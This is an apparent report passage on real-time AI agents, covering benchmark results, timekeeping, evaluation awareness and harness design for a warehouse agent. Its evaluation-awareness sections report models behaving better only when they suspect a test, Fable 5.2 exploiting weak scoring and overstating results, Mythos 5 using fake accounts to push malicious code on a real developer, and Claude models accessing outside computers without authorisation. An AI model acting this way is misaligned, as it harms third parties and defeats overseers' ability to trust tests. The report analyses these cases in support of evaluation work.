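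Tang and colleagues also used a simulated clock on which a decision that takes n tokens takes effect after n/64 seconds for every model, so faster servers give no advantage. On this clock, all four standard models in the comparison beat both streaming models. More reasoning again had mixed effects, cutting Opus 5's success rate from 44 to 30 per cent and raising Kimi K3's from 24 to 36.

These results are a little unfair to streaming models, which are mainly used for conversation. Tang and colleagues had to make Gemini Live issue commands instead of speaking. They also sent every model one screenshot per second. That is close to the rate used in training such models, but they would miss anything that happened between frames.

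Human performance depended heavily on the kind of task. In a study, 27 people succeeded at 72 per cent of the games, while the best agent succeeded at 32 per cent. On the web tasks, Astra at high effort succeeded 52 per cent of the time. The participants succeeded only 7 per cent of the time, although they could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, which helps in a game of Snake, but quick reading and background knowledge seem to matter more on an unfamiliar booking site with detailed rules.

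### Planning and reacting at the same time

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called Real-Time Reasoning Gym and an agent called AgileThinker, which combines slow reasoning with fast reactions. The test has three games. In Freeway the player crosses a road, in Snake the player collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked the player prepares meals with a partner. Each game advances after the agent generates a fixed number of tokens, even if it hasn't chosen a move. In that case, the game applies a default move, such as continuing in the same direction.

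AgileThinker runs two models side by side. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, plans without interruption. Near the end of each game step, the faster DeepSeek V3 reads the latest state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses a move. In one game of Snake, the nearest food led into a trap. When the models were run separately, V3 went for that food, while R1 recognised the trap but was still reasoning about the position two moves earlier. In AgileThinker, V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning and steered towards safer food.

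The fast model alone scored 0.89 out of 1 on easy games and 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker scored 0.88 and 0.50. Time pressure hurt the planner most. When Wen and colleagues cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner alone dropped from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker from 0.90 to 0.58. They then repeated the comparison with a real clock.

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
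|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planner alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

In this last experiment, each step of the game lasted six minutes, the time the models needed to produce about 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker is therefore good evidence that a planner and a quick model can share work when each step takes minutes, but it does not show whether the method works at the speed of an ordinary video game.

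AgileThinker also divides the time between planning and reacting in advance. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, argue that a model should learn for itself when to stop thinking. In November 2026 they published a way to train this, which has three parts:

1. The training games keep moving while the model reasons, so it loses if it thinks for too long.
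2. The harness inserts each new state of the game into the model's reasoning as soon as it appears.
3. Training starts slowly, with 1,600 tokens per game update, and gradually speeds up to as few as 50.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing traffic. The table shows how often three versions of the model won a Frogger task that none of them had trained on, in which the player has to cross and then return.

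| Tokens per update | Trained on games that wait | Trained with a fixed cap on reasoning | Trained with all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49% | 97% | 95% |
| 200 | 8% | 28% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27% | 88% |
| 50 | 0% | 24% | 69% |

The versions failed for different reasons. At 50 tokens per update, a car always hit the model trained on waiting games before the model finished thinking. The capped model always moved in time but lost 76 per cent of its games through bad moves. The fully trained model lost 19 per cent of its games by moving too late and 12 per cent by moving badly.

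Schneider and colleagues also report that AgileThinker earned 18 per cent of the available reward on unseen tasks, compared with 83 per cent for their training method. This is weak evidence about AgileThinker as Wen and colleagues used it, because the comparison version ran on the same 4-billion-parameter model and had between 50 and 400 tokens per step, whereas the original never had fewer than 4,000. The training method requires a world whose clock the trainer can slow down, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a large model or outside simple games.

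### Noticing, understanding and predicting

*AI Awareness* describes how Endsley tested people's perception, comprehension and projection by pausing simulated air battles to question the participants. A tester could also pause one of these games and ask a model what has just changed, what the change means for the goal and what the screen will show in two seconds. The real-time benchmarks mostly score whether the agent won, so they provide only indirect evidence of these three abilities.

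The best evidence about perception comes from failures. Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review failed live runs and assign each a main cause. It attributed 9 per cent of the 2,326 failures to not tracking a change, 13 per cent to acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 19 per cent to reasoning for too long. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to close bookings for two cancelled cruises. It closed both, but an update at 100 seconds reopened one of them. Sol received a screen showing this at 106 seconds, waited ten seconds and moved on. Because the new information was in its input, Sol could equally have failed to perceive the change or failed to understand it, and Tang and colleagues' label covers both.

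Agents may also stop checking their surroundings. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a grid game where they could see only nearby squares. The conditions for moving could shift every 25 steps, and the game occasionally moved the player somewhere else. The stronger models used their scanning and measuring actions mostly in the first few steps and almost never afterward, and no model won more than half its games. Speed played no part because the game waits for each move. But scanning used energy, so some of the decline in scanning may have been a sensible way to save energy once a model had seen most of a small grid.

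The clearest result on comprehension comes from a comparison in Schneider and colleagues' training between models that received new game states while reasoning and models that received them only after acting. On Snake with 200 tokens per update, receiving states during reasoning raised the reward from 0.56 to 0.94. At 100 tokens the gain was only 0.03, presumably because the model had too little time to reconsider. A small model can therefore learn to revise its understanding of events while reasoning, given enough time between updates. Aggarwal and Welleck found a different weakness in GPT-6 Luna. Telling it the rules of unfamiliar games raised its pass rate from 11 to 16 per cent, so part of its difficulty was learning from experience how each game worked.

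Projection has the least direct evidence, although it matters most for a slow agent, because an accurate prediction can make up for an old observation. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes predicting a single step, simulating many steps under different actions, and revising the prediction method when it fails. Astra's script for the gears shows that it can set up a single-step prediction. When it played a driving game without code, though, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right, waited for one second and crashed.

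In Wen and colleagues' Snake games, the planner often crashed because the snake had moved on while the planner was reasoning. These crashes were avoidable, since the snake's movement was entirely predictable, but avoiding them would have required an estimate of how long the planner's own reasoning would take.

### Whether models can tell how much time has passed

A model does no computation while it waits for input, so it can't detect a pause. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that a model could in principle estimate elapsed time while it writes from the number of tokens, but only if it has information about its own speed. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, a thousand tokens took 47 seconds. The same model on faster servers would take less time, so the estimate would have to change.

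In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how well current agents manage this on 222 tasks. They asked each agent to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. In separate runs, they asked it to predict how long a task would take and to say afterwards how long it had taken. The table gives typical errors as factors, so 2 means half or double the correct time.

| Agent | Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | Error in following a request | Error in forecasting | Error in recalling, without time cues |
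|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With the full record of a run in its context, Sol recalled the run's duration almost perfectly, with an error of 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues, the error grew to 5.4, mostly because of short questions. The agents seem to work out the time from what they can read.

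An agent with access to a clock may still check it too late. Fable 5.1 once had 75 seconds to spend on a question but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time, explaining that it wanted to pace itself. It answered 15 minutes after the start. Astra kept time much better, but in 14 of 158 runs it appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up. An operator who asks for an hour's work should check what the agent did as well as when it stopped.

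Regularly telling a model the time is more reliable than expecting it to keep count. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compares negotiating agents that are told the time limit once with agents that also see the remaining seconds at every turn, and finds an advantage for the agents that see the remaining seconds. *ChronoState* (2026) explores a more radical design, in which the model receives the elapsed time as a separate signal and never as text.

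Knowing the time is useful only if the agent recognises what has become outdated. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked about it again. Each conversation had three versions that differed only in the delay before the last message. People judged whether the agent should answer directly or check again, and the researchers kept only the cases where the judges were confident. The score averages the model's accuracy on cases that needed a fresh check and cases that didn't, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

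None of the 18 models scored more than slightly above 55 per cent without timestamps, or above 65 per cent with them. When given timestamps, most checked more often in all cases, even when the fact was unlikely to have changed. They also checked more as conversations got longer, which suggests that they judged elapsed time by the number of messages. This would be the wrong habit for the warehouse agent on a quiet night. If no messages arrive between 02:10 and 05:00, the stock figure from 02:10 is still the latest message in the context, although the day shift may have started taking goods off the shelves.

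A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect. Worked examples of when to check helped reasoning models such as o3, and training on human judgements produced large gains in models of up to 8 billion parameters. All 18 models are now old, and Astra's results on *AgentTime* suggest that newer ones may do better. But recognising that a stock figure is out of date is a different skill from keeping to a requested hour, so operators should test it directly.

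### Milliseconds, minutes and days

Whether a model can keep up depends mainly on the deadline. Suppose a conveyor belt in the warehouse must stop within 100 milliseconds of a jam. Even Jev, the fastest model in Tang and colleagues' comparison, takes almost five times as long to decide. Ordinary software or a small specialised controller has to stop the belt, though a language model could help write it beforehand, as Astra did for the rotating keyboard. Research on robots is also reducing the delay that reasoning adds. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) trained robot-control models on written reasoning but let them act without writing any. These models succeeded as often as models that reasoned in text first, with up to 3.4 times less delay.

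Deadlines of minutes suit current models much better. If the carrier cancels a truck at 03:00 and the agent has until 04:30 to book another, a 30-second response uses less than 1 per cent of the available time. Facts that change quickly can still go out of date before the model responds. If the stock of pumps changes every ten minutes on average, about one 30-second decision in twenty will use an outdated count, so the database should check the count again before it accepts a reservation.

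The greater risk at this scale is that an agent schedules an action and never confirms that it worked. *Words to World* (2026) reports on 15 tasks with timing requirements in a simulated home, where conditions keep changing while the agent reasons. To meet every requirement of a task, an agent had to schedule future actions, track pending ones and check that each had the intended effect in time. Claude Opus 5 did this on ten tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on eight each. With only 15 tasks, the difference could easily be chance.

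When information goes out of date over days, the model's speed hardly matters. Suppose a supplier changes its prices once a week on average and the warehouse agent orders from a quote that is two days old. The chance that the price still holds is e^(−2/7), or about 75 per cent. Responding in six seconds instead of sixty would raise that chance by less than 0.01 percentage points, whereas asking for a new quote just before ordering would raise it to nearly 100 per cent.

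## Testing what a model knows about its own circumstances

An agent can notice within seconds that a truck has been cancelled and still be wrong about what day it is or whether the truck exists. Training gives a model general facts about language models, the companies that build them and how people test them, up to the date the training text ends. Everything more specific has to come from the current context, including today's date, who is running the model and whether the orders it receives are real.

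A model needs both its training and its context to work out its circumstances. It may have learned in training that researchers test agents on simulated businesses, but it needs clues in the context to infer that a particular business may be simulated.

### Working out the date from a delivery request

Suppose the warehouse agent's training text ends in February 2026 and the harness never states the date. A customer asks for delivery by Friday 4 December. 4 December fell on a Friday in 2015 and 2020, and next does in 2026 and 2037. The order is for a pump that its maker announced in January 2026, which rules out the earlier years, and few companies would still be running the same model in 2037. The agent can conclude that it is late 2026, about nine months after its training text ends.

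A model can use the details it encounters to judge whether its deployment is real. Misspelt addresses and a supplier who takes three days to answer suggest a real business, while perfectly tidy records and customers who all write in the same style suggest a simulation.

Without clues to the current date, a model has to rely on its training data, which covers the last few months before the cutoff thinly because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards. It may therefore place the present too early and reject a genuine invoice from November as misdated.

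An outdated clue can do more harm than a missing one, because the agent has no obvious reason to doubt it. If the harness wrote "Today is 4 December" when the session began and never updated it, then on 14 December the agent would think that an order due on the 10th still had six days to go. Similarly, the distributor might test the agent on invented orders, with an instruction that nothing is real, and forget to delete the instruction before connecting the live database. The agent might then cancel the hospital's real order for pumps as an experiment.

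Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents with real systems, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

### Can a model tell a test from real use?

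Most of the research concerns whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The Situational Awareness Dataset, an early benchmark published by Laine and colleagues in 2024, covered seven components of self-knowledge. For one of them, the model read short excerpts and had to say whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment.

Short excerpts can give themselves away by their format. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses three categories of clue, which Needham and colleagues had proposed in 2025:

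- the form of the task, such as multiple-choice questions or unnaturally formal wording
- a benchmark the model remembers from training
- a situation that seems designed to probe one particular ability

As the title indicates, larger models rely more on the situation and less on the form. This is a problem for testers, who can easily rewrite a multiple-choice question but can't easily remove the temptation from a test of whether a model resists temptation. Models can also identify the testers. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Meta's Muse Spark named METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations built to tempt a model into misbehaving.

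*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can tell evaluations from real use, using 413 whole transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about where it came from. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. The researchers choose the questions separately for each model, because a set that works well for one can perform near chance for another.

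The results are summarised as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real transcript, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each commercial developer did best.

The score of 0.89 is partly due to the makeup of the collection. About 44 per cent of the real transcripts show agents at work, compared with 24 per cent of the evaluations, so a model that labelled every agent transcript as real and every chat as a test would reach about 0.60. The model that wrote a transcript also matters. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic, and Li and colleagues developed a correction for such differences. Still, 0.89 is well above what the mix of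 formats alone would produce.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not mention it unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Anyone relying on the models' own remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

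### Considering a test and detecting one

In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

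The 96 per cent figure does not show how often Mythos 5.2 detects tests, because it includes runs in which the model raised the possibility and then dismissed it. More importantly, every run was a test, so the figure leaves out how often the model has the same thought during real work. A model that suspected a test in every task would score highly without being able to tell tests from real work.

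Let a be the share of tests in which a model considers that it is being tested, b the share of real sessions in which it does so, and π the share of all its sessions that are tests. When the model considers the possibility, the chance that it really is in a test is

P(test | considers) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

The table uses 0.96 for a and tries three invented values of b.

| Real sessions in which the model considers a test | Chance of a test, if half of all sessions are tests | Chance of a test, if one session in 1,000 is |
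|---|---|---|
| 96% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 48% | 67% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 95% | 1.9% |

In the first row, the thought carries no information. In the last row, it would be a good detector in a laboratory but a poor one in a warehouse where tests are rare, unless the model also accounted for their rarity.

The 96 per cent is still a concern, because a model that behaves better whenever it thinks a test is possible would behave better in nearly all of these runs, whether or not it could tell tests from real work. That may be the bigger problem for someone interpreting the test results.

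### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic measured whether awareness of a test affected its models' choices. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts from behavioural audits, and a judge scored how far that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The score reached the threshold for such a link in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of which way the choices changed, or by how much. A model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or accepted one because it thought nobody would get hurt.

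In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment on the closely related Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment used a honeypot in which the model could cheat by taking a shortcut. peralice then added a line at the start of the prompt that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line added, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

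The work took a couple of days and covers a single environment, and its author calls it tentative, but another of peralice's results points the same way. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on a set of honeypots, a third as often as Opus 5.5. On an ordinary coding task, however, it exploited weak scoring and seemed to overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If that holds up, Fable 5.2's apparent honesty depends partly on recognising when it is being tested for honesty.

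Earlier findings are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that reducing a model's covert harmful behaviour was possible by adding awareness of evaluation, and that removing this awareness increased the behaviour. The results are compatible if a model's remarks about testing are a poor sign of whether it has recognised a test, as the Opus 4.6 figures also suggest.

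*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### A vending machine the model had read about

Claude Fable 5.2 was also tested on Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on what Andon Labs posted about the runs, describes how the model recognized the benchmark. Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a set-up. It also thought customers' complaints were test questions and doubted that the people it traded with were real.

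It also ran the business too cautiously, placing orders too small for wholesale prices. It negotiated poorly, paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods, and had trouble with its memory. It finished twelfth with an average of $9,628.48, while Gemini 4 Carbon made $16,484.21.

Commentators quickly connected the suspicion with the score. Fable 5.2's suspicion was largely right, because its suppliers and customers were simulated and Andon Labs did plan the trouble they caused, so calling the model "paranoid" is questionable. peralice used that word in the original title of the post on cheating, then withdrew it after a reader's comment.

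The model reasoned less well about how to act on its conclusion. A simulated supplier that takes the money and disappears reduces the balance just as a real one would, so caution towards suppliers made sense, but knowing that they were simulated was no reason to give up bulk discounts. According to 新智元, Andon Labs considered the model's reluctance to take risks only part of the explanation for its result. Fable 5.2 made about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the score alone doesn't show that suspicion held it back. To find out how the suspicion affected the result, a tester would have to disguise the benchmark, or tell the model plainly that everything is simulated and only the balance counts, and compare the results.

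The runs illustrate how little the two kinds of situational awareness are related. Fable 5.2 correctly identified its circumstances, down to the structure of the demand model, but it did worse than eleven others at tracking prices, stock and deliveries. An agent that remembers that every product has a price elasticity still has to change the price of a can of soda and watch the sales to learn its elasticity.

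### Real people taken for simulated ones

The same suspicion can be wrong, and the consequences can be worse than small orders. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

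Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original incident as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. As in the original, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that everything is simulated can't explain those attacks, and the belief may be more like an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that nobody is real.

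Training may encourage models to mistake real events for staged ones. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, another LessWrong post, quotes Mythos 5's proposed change to Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which would have acknowledged that training environments "can be difficult to tell apart from real usage". Most of the suppliers, customers and developers an agent deals with in training are presumably invented. An agent that expects the same in a real warehouse could conclude that someone had staged the cancellations if three carriers cancelled at once one night.

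Newer models behaved better when the researchers repeated the scenario, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models could be better trained or just better at recognising the test, and these explanations have very different implications for a distributor choosing a model.

### What happens as the run gets longer

Good behaviour that lasts only as long as the test, the danger Apollo Research (2026) warns of, is harder to rule out for long runs, because a long simulation is harder to disguise than a short one. If each step has a small chance s of exposing the simulation, for example through a supplier who answers at an impossible hour, the chance that the model has met at least one such clue after n steps is

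1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at one in a thousand, this is 10 per cent after 100 steps and 95 per cent after 3,000, about the length of the shorter Vending-Bench 2 runs. The test that most resembles a months-long deployment is therefore the one a model is most likely to recognise as a test. In a real deployment, by contrast, each week of goods that arrive and customers who pay is further evidence that the business is real. A tester can't assume that an agent on its ninetieth day has the same beliefs about its circumstances as it had in a two-hour test.

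More evidence doesn't guarantee more accurate beliefs, though. Compaction can drop the one line that identifies a test system, old dates can pile up in the context, and an agent can write a wrong conclusion into its notes, as Claudius did after claiming to be human for a day. The figures above don't show whether accuracy rises or falls during a run, because each is an average over finished transcripts or whole runs, not a comparison of the same agent's beliefs at different points.

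An operator could make that comparison directly. At steps 10, 500 and 5,000, the harness would copy the warehouse agent's session and ask the copy for the date, the name of the company it works for, whether its actions affect real goods, and how likely it is that someone is testing it. Using a copy keeps the questions out of the working agent's history, where they might make it suspicious. The operator needs to do this in both the live warehouse and a simulated one, because an agent that puts the chance of a test at 90 per cent in both has not shown that it can tell them apart.

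## How to keep a continuously running model coherent and up to date

A company that rents a model can't change the model's weights, so it has to use the harness to keep a long run coherent and up to date. Someone setting up an agent like the one in the warehouse will face the choices below in roughly this order.

### How often to wake the model

The harness wakes the agent by calling the model to look at the situation. The agent responds late if these calls are too rare. When they are too frequent, the agent reports hundreds of times that nothing has happened, and the distributor pays for those replies, which accumulate in the context.

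*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to wait, using 100 monitoring tasks on imitation websites, such as applying for a job when a suitable advertisement appears. One agent had a tool that let it sleep for a time it chose. The other could name a condition to wait for, and ordinary software then checked the page every second and called the model only when new text appeared. On tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 succeeded 69 per cent of the time when it waited for a condition, at a median cost of $0.48 per task, and 56 per cent of the time when it slept, at a median cost of $4.65. The sleeping agent reacted about 16 seconds faster, but it often gave up before the event happened.

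Waiting for a condition works less well when the page doesn't display the change. On ten-minute tasks that required the agent to act, for example by opening messages to look for an attachment, the sleeping agent scored slightly higher than the waiting one, at 60 per cent against 50. An agent that wakes on events therefore still needs a timer as a fallback.

The agent is a poor choice to schedule its own wake-ups. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) ran agents through simulated weeks of real news, prices and social media posts. One agent delivered a daily digest for a week, slept for three weeks and tried to hand in the missing digests on the last day. Agents also tended to keep whatever wake-up interval they chose at the start. On a task of spotting popular posts, a run of Qwen3.7-plus that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38.

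Scheduled agents did much better than sleeping agents on two routine web browser tasks, where the sleeping agents sometimes skipped entire days. On a forecasting task, however, scheduled agents woke most often and did worse, because they kept pushing their forecasts closer to certainty. A sensible compromise is for the harness to set a basic schedule and let the agent add wakes but not remove any.

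The best interval also depends on cost. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces guidance from a deployed harness that the agent should not poll for anything the harness will report anyway, and should use a long interval as a fallback. An agent that checks an eight-minute job every minute uses the stored context eight times just to learn that the job has finished.

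A small model can also filter events before they reach the large one. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one that takes 11 milliseconds per event to decide whether a desktop assistant should offer help and which files are relevant. It improved the suggestions of all 14 language models tested, by an average of 16.7 points on a score that penalises false alarms and missed opportunities. Deciding when to act explains only a small part of this gain, adding 3.2 points over calling the language model at every event with the same list of files.

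### When to reset

The case for resetting the context often while keeping the files is strongest when the agent can easily look things up again. *When History Is Multimodal* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on four sets of web research questions and varied only what happened to older history once the context passed 64,000 tokens.

| Treatment of older history | Correct answers (%) |
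|---|---|
| Keep everything | 69.0 |
| Drop older tool results | 72.6 |
| Replace with a summary | 73.1 |
| Discard | 73.7 |

Most of the gap between keeping and discarding came from one of the four sets. Su and colleagues point out that discarding can help by giving the agent another attempt at the question, so a cleaner context may not explain the whole gain. When the research involved images, discarding did slightly worse than keeping everything.

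*Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) found the opposite on 40 desktop computer tasks, where dropping old messages and summarising them both lowered scores. A half-finished spreadsheet is harder to reconstruct than the results of a web search. In the warehouse, too, some information is harder to recover than the rest. The agent can query the stock level again at any time, but if the hospital reserved its pumps by telephone, the agent's note may be the only record.

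The safest time for a context reset is between orders, after the harness has confirmed that the agent has written its notes. A full reset, which also discards the files, is better kept for tests on a copy of the system.

### What to keep outside the context

An agent should store anything it would need after a context reset in a file or database. *Pack Light, CarryOn* describes a system that keeps structured records of the things the agent is working with. The system raised the average share of each task completed to 55.93 per cent, the best result in the comparison, but it fully completed only 22.5 per cent of tasks, the same as an agent with an uncompressed history.

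A useful entry records more than a number. For the hospital, it might read:

> Hold 10 pumps for the hospital. Source: call logged Monday 17:20. Last confirmed: Thursday 09:00. Expires: Friday 18:00. Only the sales manager can release it.

The source lets a later session check the claim, and the expiry date stops the hold from lasting forever. The file should leave out anything another system already records reliably. If the agent copies the stock level into its notes, the copy will soon be wrong, and the agent may trust it anyway.

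Future actions need the same treatment. Ding and colleagues report that, as their context grows, agents become much worse at acting on a stored condition without being prompted. An instruction such as "Chase the supplier if there is no reply by noon" should therefore be a timed job in the harness as well as a line in the notes.

In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) recommends writing down what counts as finished before the work starts, so that the agent can't quietly change the definition. He also recommends a separate evaluator, because models grade their own work too generously. His advice draws on products from Anthropic, Cursor and Google, so it shows which practices builders have converged on, but it doesn't measure how much each one helps.

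### When to compact

If the context fills while the agent is in the middle of an order, compaction is better than losing track of the order. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) identifies two limits that better-written summaries can't remove. The model writes each summary without knowing the next question, and it starts from the previous summary, so information dropped from one summary can't return in the next. If the original log is kept, the harness can avoid the second limit by building a fresh summary from it, but this takes more compute.

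Compaction can drop the operator's rules, so they belong in the system message where possible. For rules that arrive later, Chen proposes pinning, in which software extracts the rule and keeps it outside the summary. Pinning works only for rules stated in words the software can quote, so it could preserve the sales manager's ban on sharing customers' names but not an unspoken understanding that the agent should be discreet. An attacker can also defeat pinning by posing as the operator in a recent message.

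Osmani reports that Anthropic found summaries were not enough for very long jobs, so it switched to ending the session and rebuilding it from a structured handoff file. Su and colleagues found that a summary and an empty context worked almost equally well, so the choice depends mostly on whether the agent is between tasks.

### What durable execution recovers

Over several weeks, some part of the system will crash. Durable execution is a way of writing programs that survive crashes. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains, the runtime records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning and uses the recorded results instead of repeating those steps, until it reaches the point where it stopped.

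Suppose the server fails after the warehouse agent has read the stock, reserved 36 pumps and asked the night manager to approve a truck. When the program restarts, it takes the stock figure and the reservation from the record and goes back to waiting for the manager, without reserving another 36 pumps.

A program can still fail between taking an action and recording it. If the server fails after the carrier accepts a booking but before the runtime saves the confirmation, the program will book again. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend attaching a unique marker to each request and searching for that marker before retrying. Searching for a similar booking isn't enough, because a truck to the same city could be someone else's. If the marker is on a booking with different details, the program should stop and report it, since something has changed unexpectedly.

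Prakash's article has a section, "Durable is not the same as correct", that covers outcomes the agent never sees and changes that happen while it waits. A record preserves bad decisions as well as good ones. If the agent wrongly promised the hospital's pumps at 02:10, the program will restore that promise after the crash. Recorded observations can also be out of date. If the record from 02:10 lists 46 pumps and the program restarts at 05:00, it continues with 46, even if the day shift has sold half of them.

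### What to recheck before acting

An agent working from an old observation should check the facts that matter at the moment it acts. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this on 16 kinds of operation in a real database, while another program changed the data between the agent's read and its action. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an updated audit note, didn't matter.

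| Check before writing | Unsafe writes, as a share of all attempts (%) | Harmless changes that blocked the action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0 |
| Read again, then write separately | 45.5 | 0 |
| Refuse if the record has changed at all | 0 | 80 |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0 | 100 |
| Test the conditions inside the write itself | 0 | 0 |

The results in the second row are worse than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers forced each change into the tiny gap between the second reading and the write. When changes came at random times, reading again left at most 0.2 per cent of writes unsafe, compared with as many as 66 per cent without a check. Testing the conditions inside the write, usually in a single database statement, removes the gap. For the warehouse, that statement would reserve 36 pumps only if the order is still open and the stock minus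 all holds is at least 36.

The method protects only against hazards that the declared conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside those conditions, such as an expired approval, and the method missed all five. The harness should also supply any version number used in a check. When models supplied it themselves, some gave the wrong number, and 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes.

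When a database refuses an agent's action, the refusal message should include the reason. When the message included only the fact that the record's version had changed, and the agent could see only a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agent retried the unsafe action 48 per cent of the time. This fell to 1.6 per cent when the message included the failed condition and the current value. The tests used small open models, so stronger models may handle vague refusals better. The database blocks the repeated attempts in either case.

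### When to call a person

A fixed list of decisions that require a call to the night manager is more reliable than having the agent call whenever it reports low confidence. The list covers actions that are expensive, hard to reverse or outside the agent's authority. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the models' stated confidence was close to useless for predicting which actions were unsafe, and a model's confidence can't reflect a change it hasn't seen.

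In borderline cases, suppose waking the manager costs the distributor £15 in lost time and a wrong booking costs £400. A call is then worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 15/400, or about 4 per cent. The distributor should estimate that chance from past bookings of the same kind.

Approvals also go out of date. Ding and colleagues note that an action someone authorised last week may no longer be permitted. If the manager approves a £300 truck at 22:00, the approval should specify the price, the route and an expiry time, and the harness should check all three before booking.

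### Levels, ticks and cascaded intelligence

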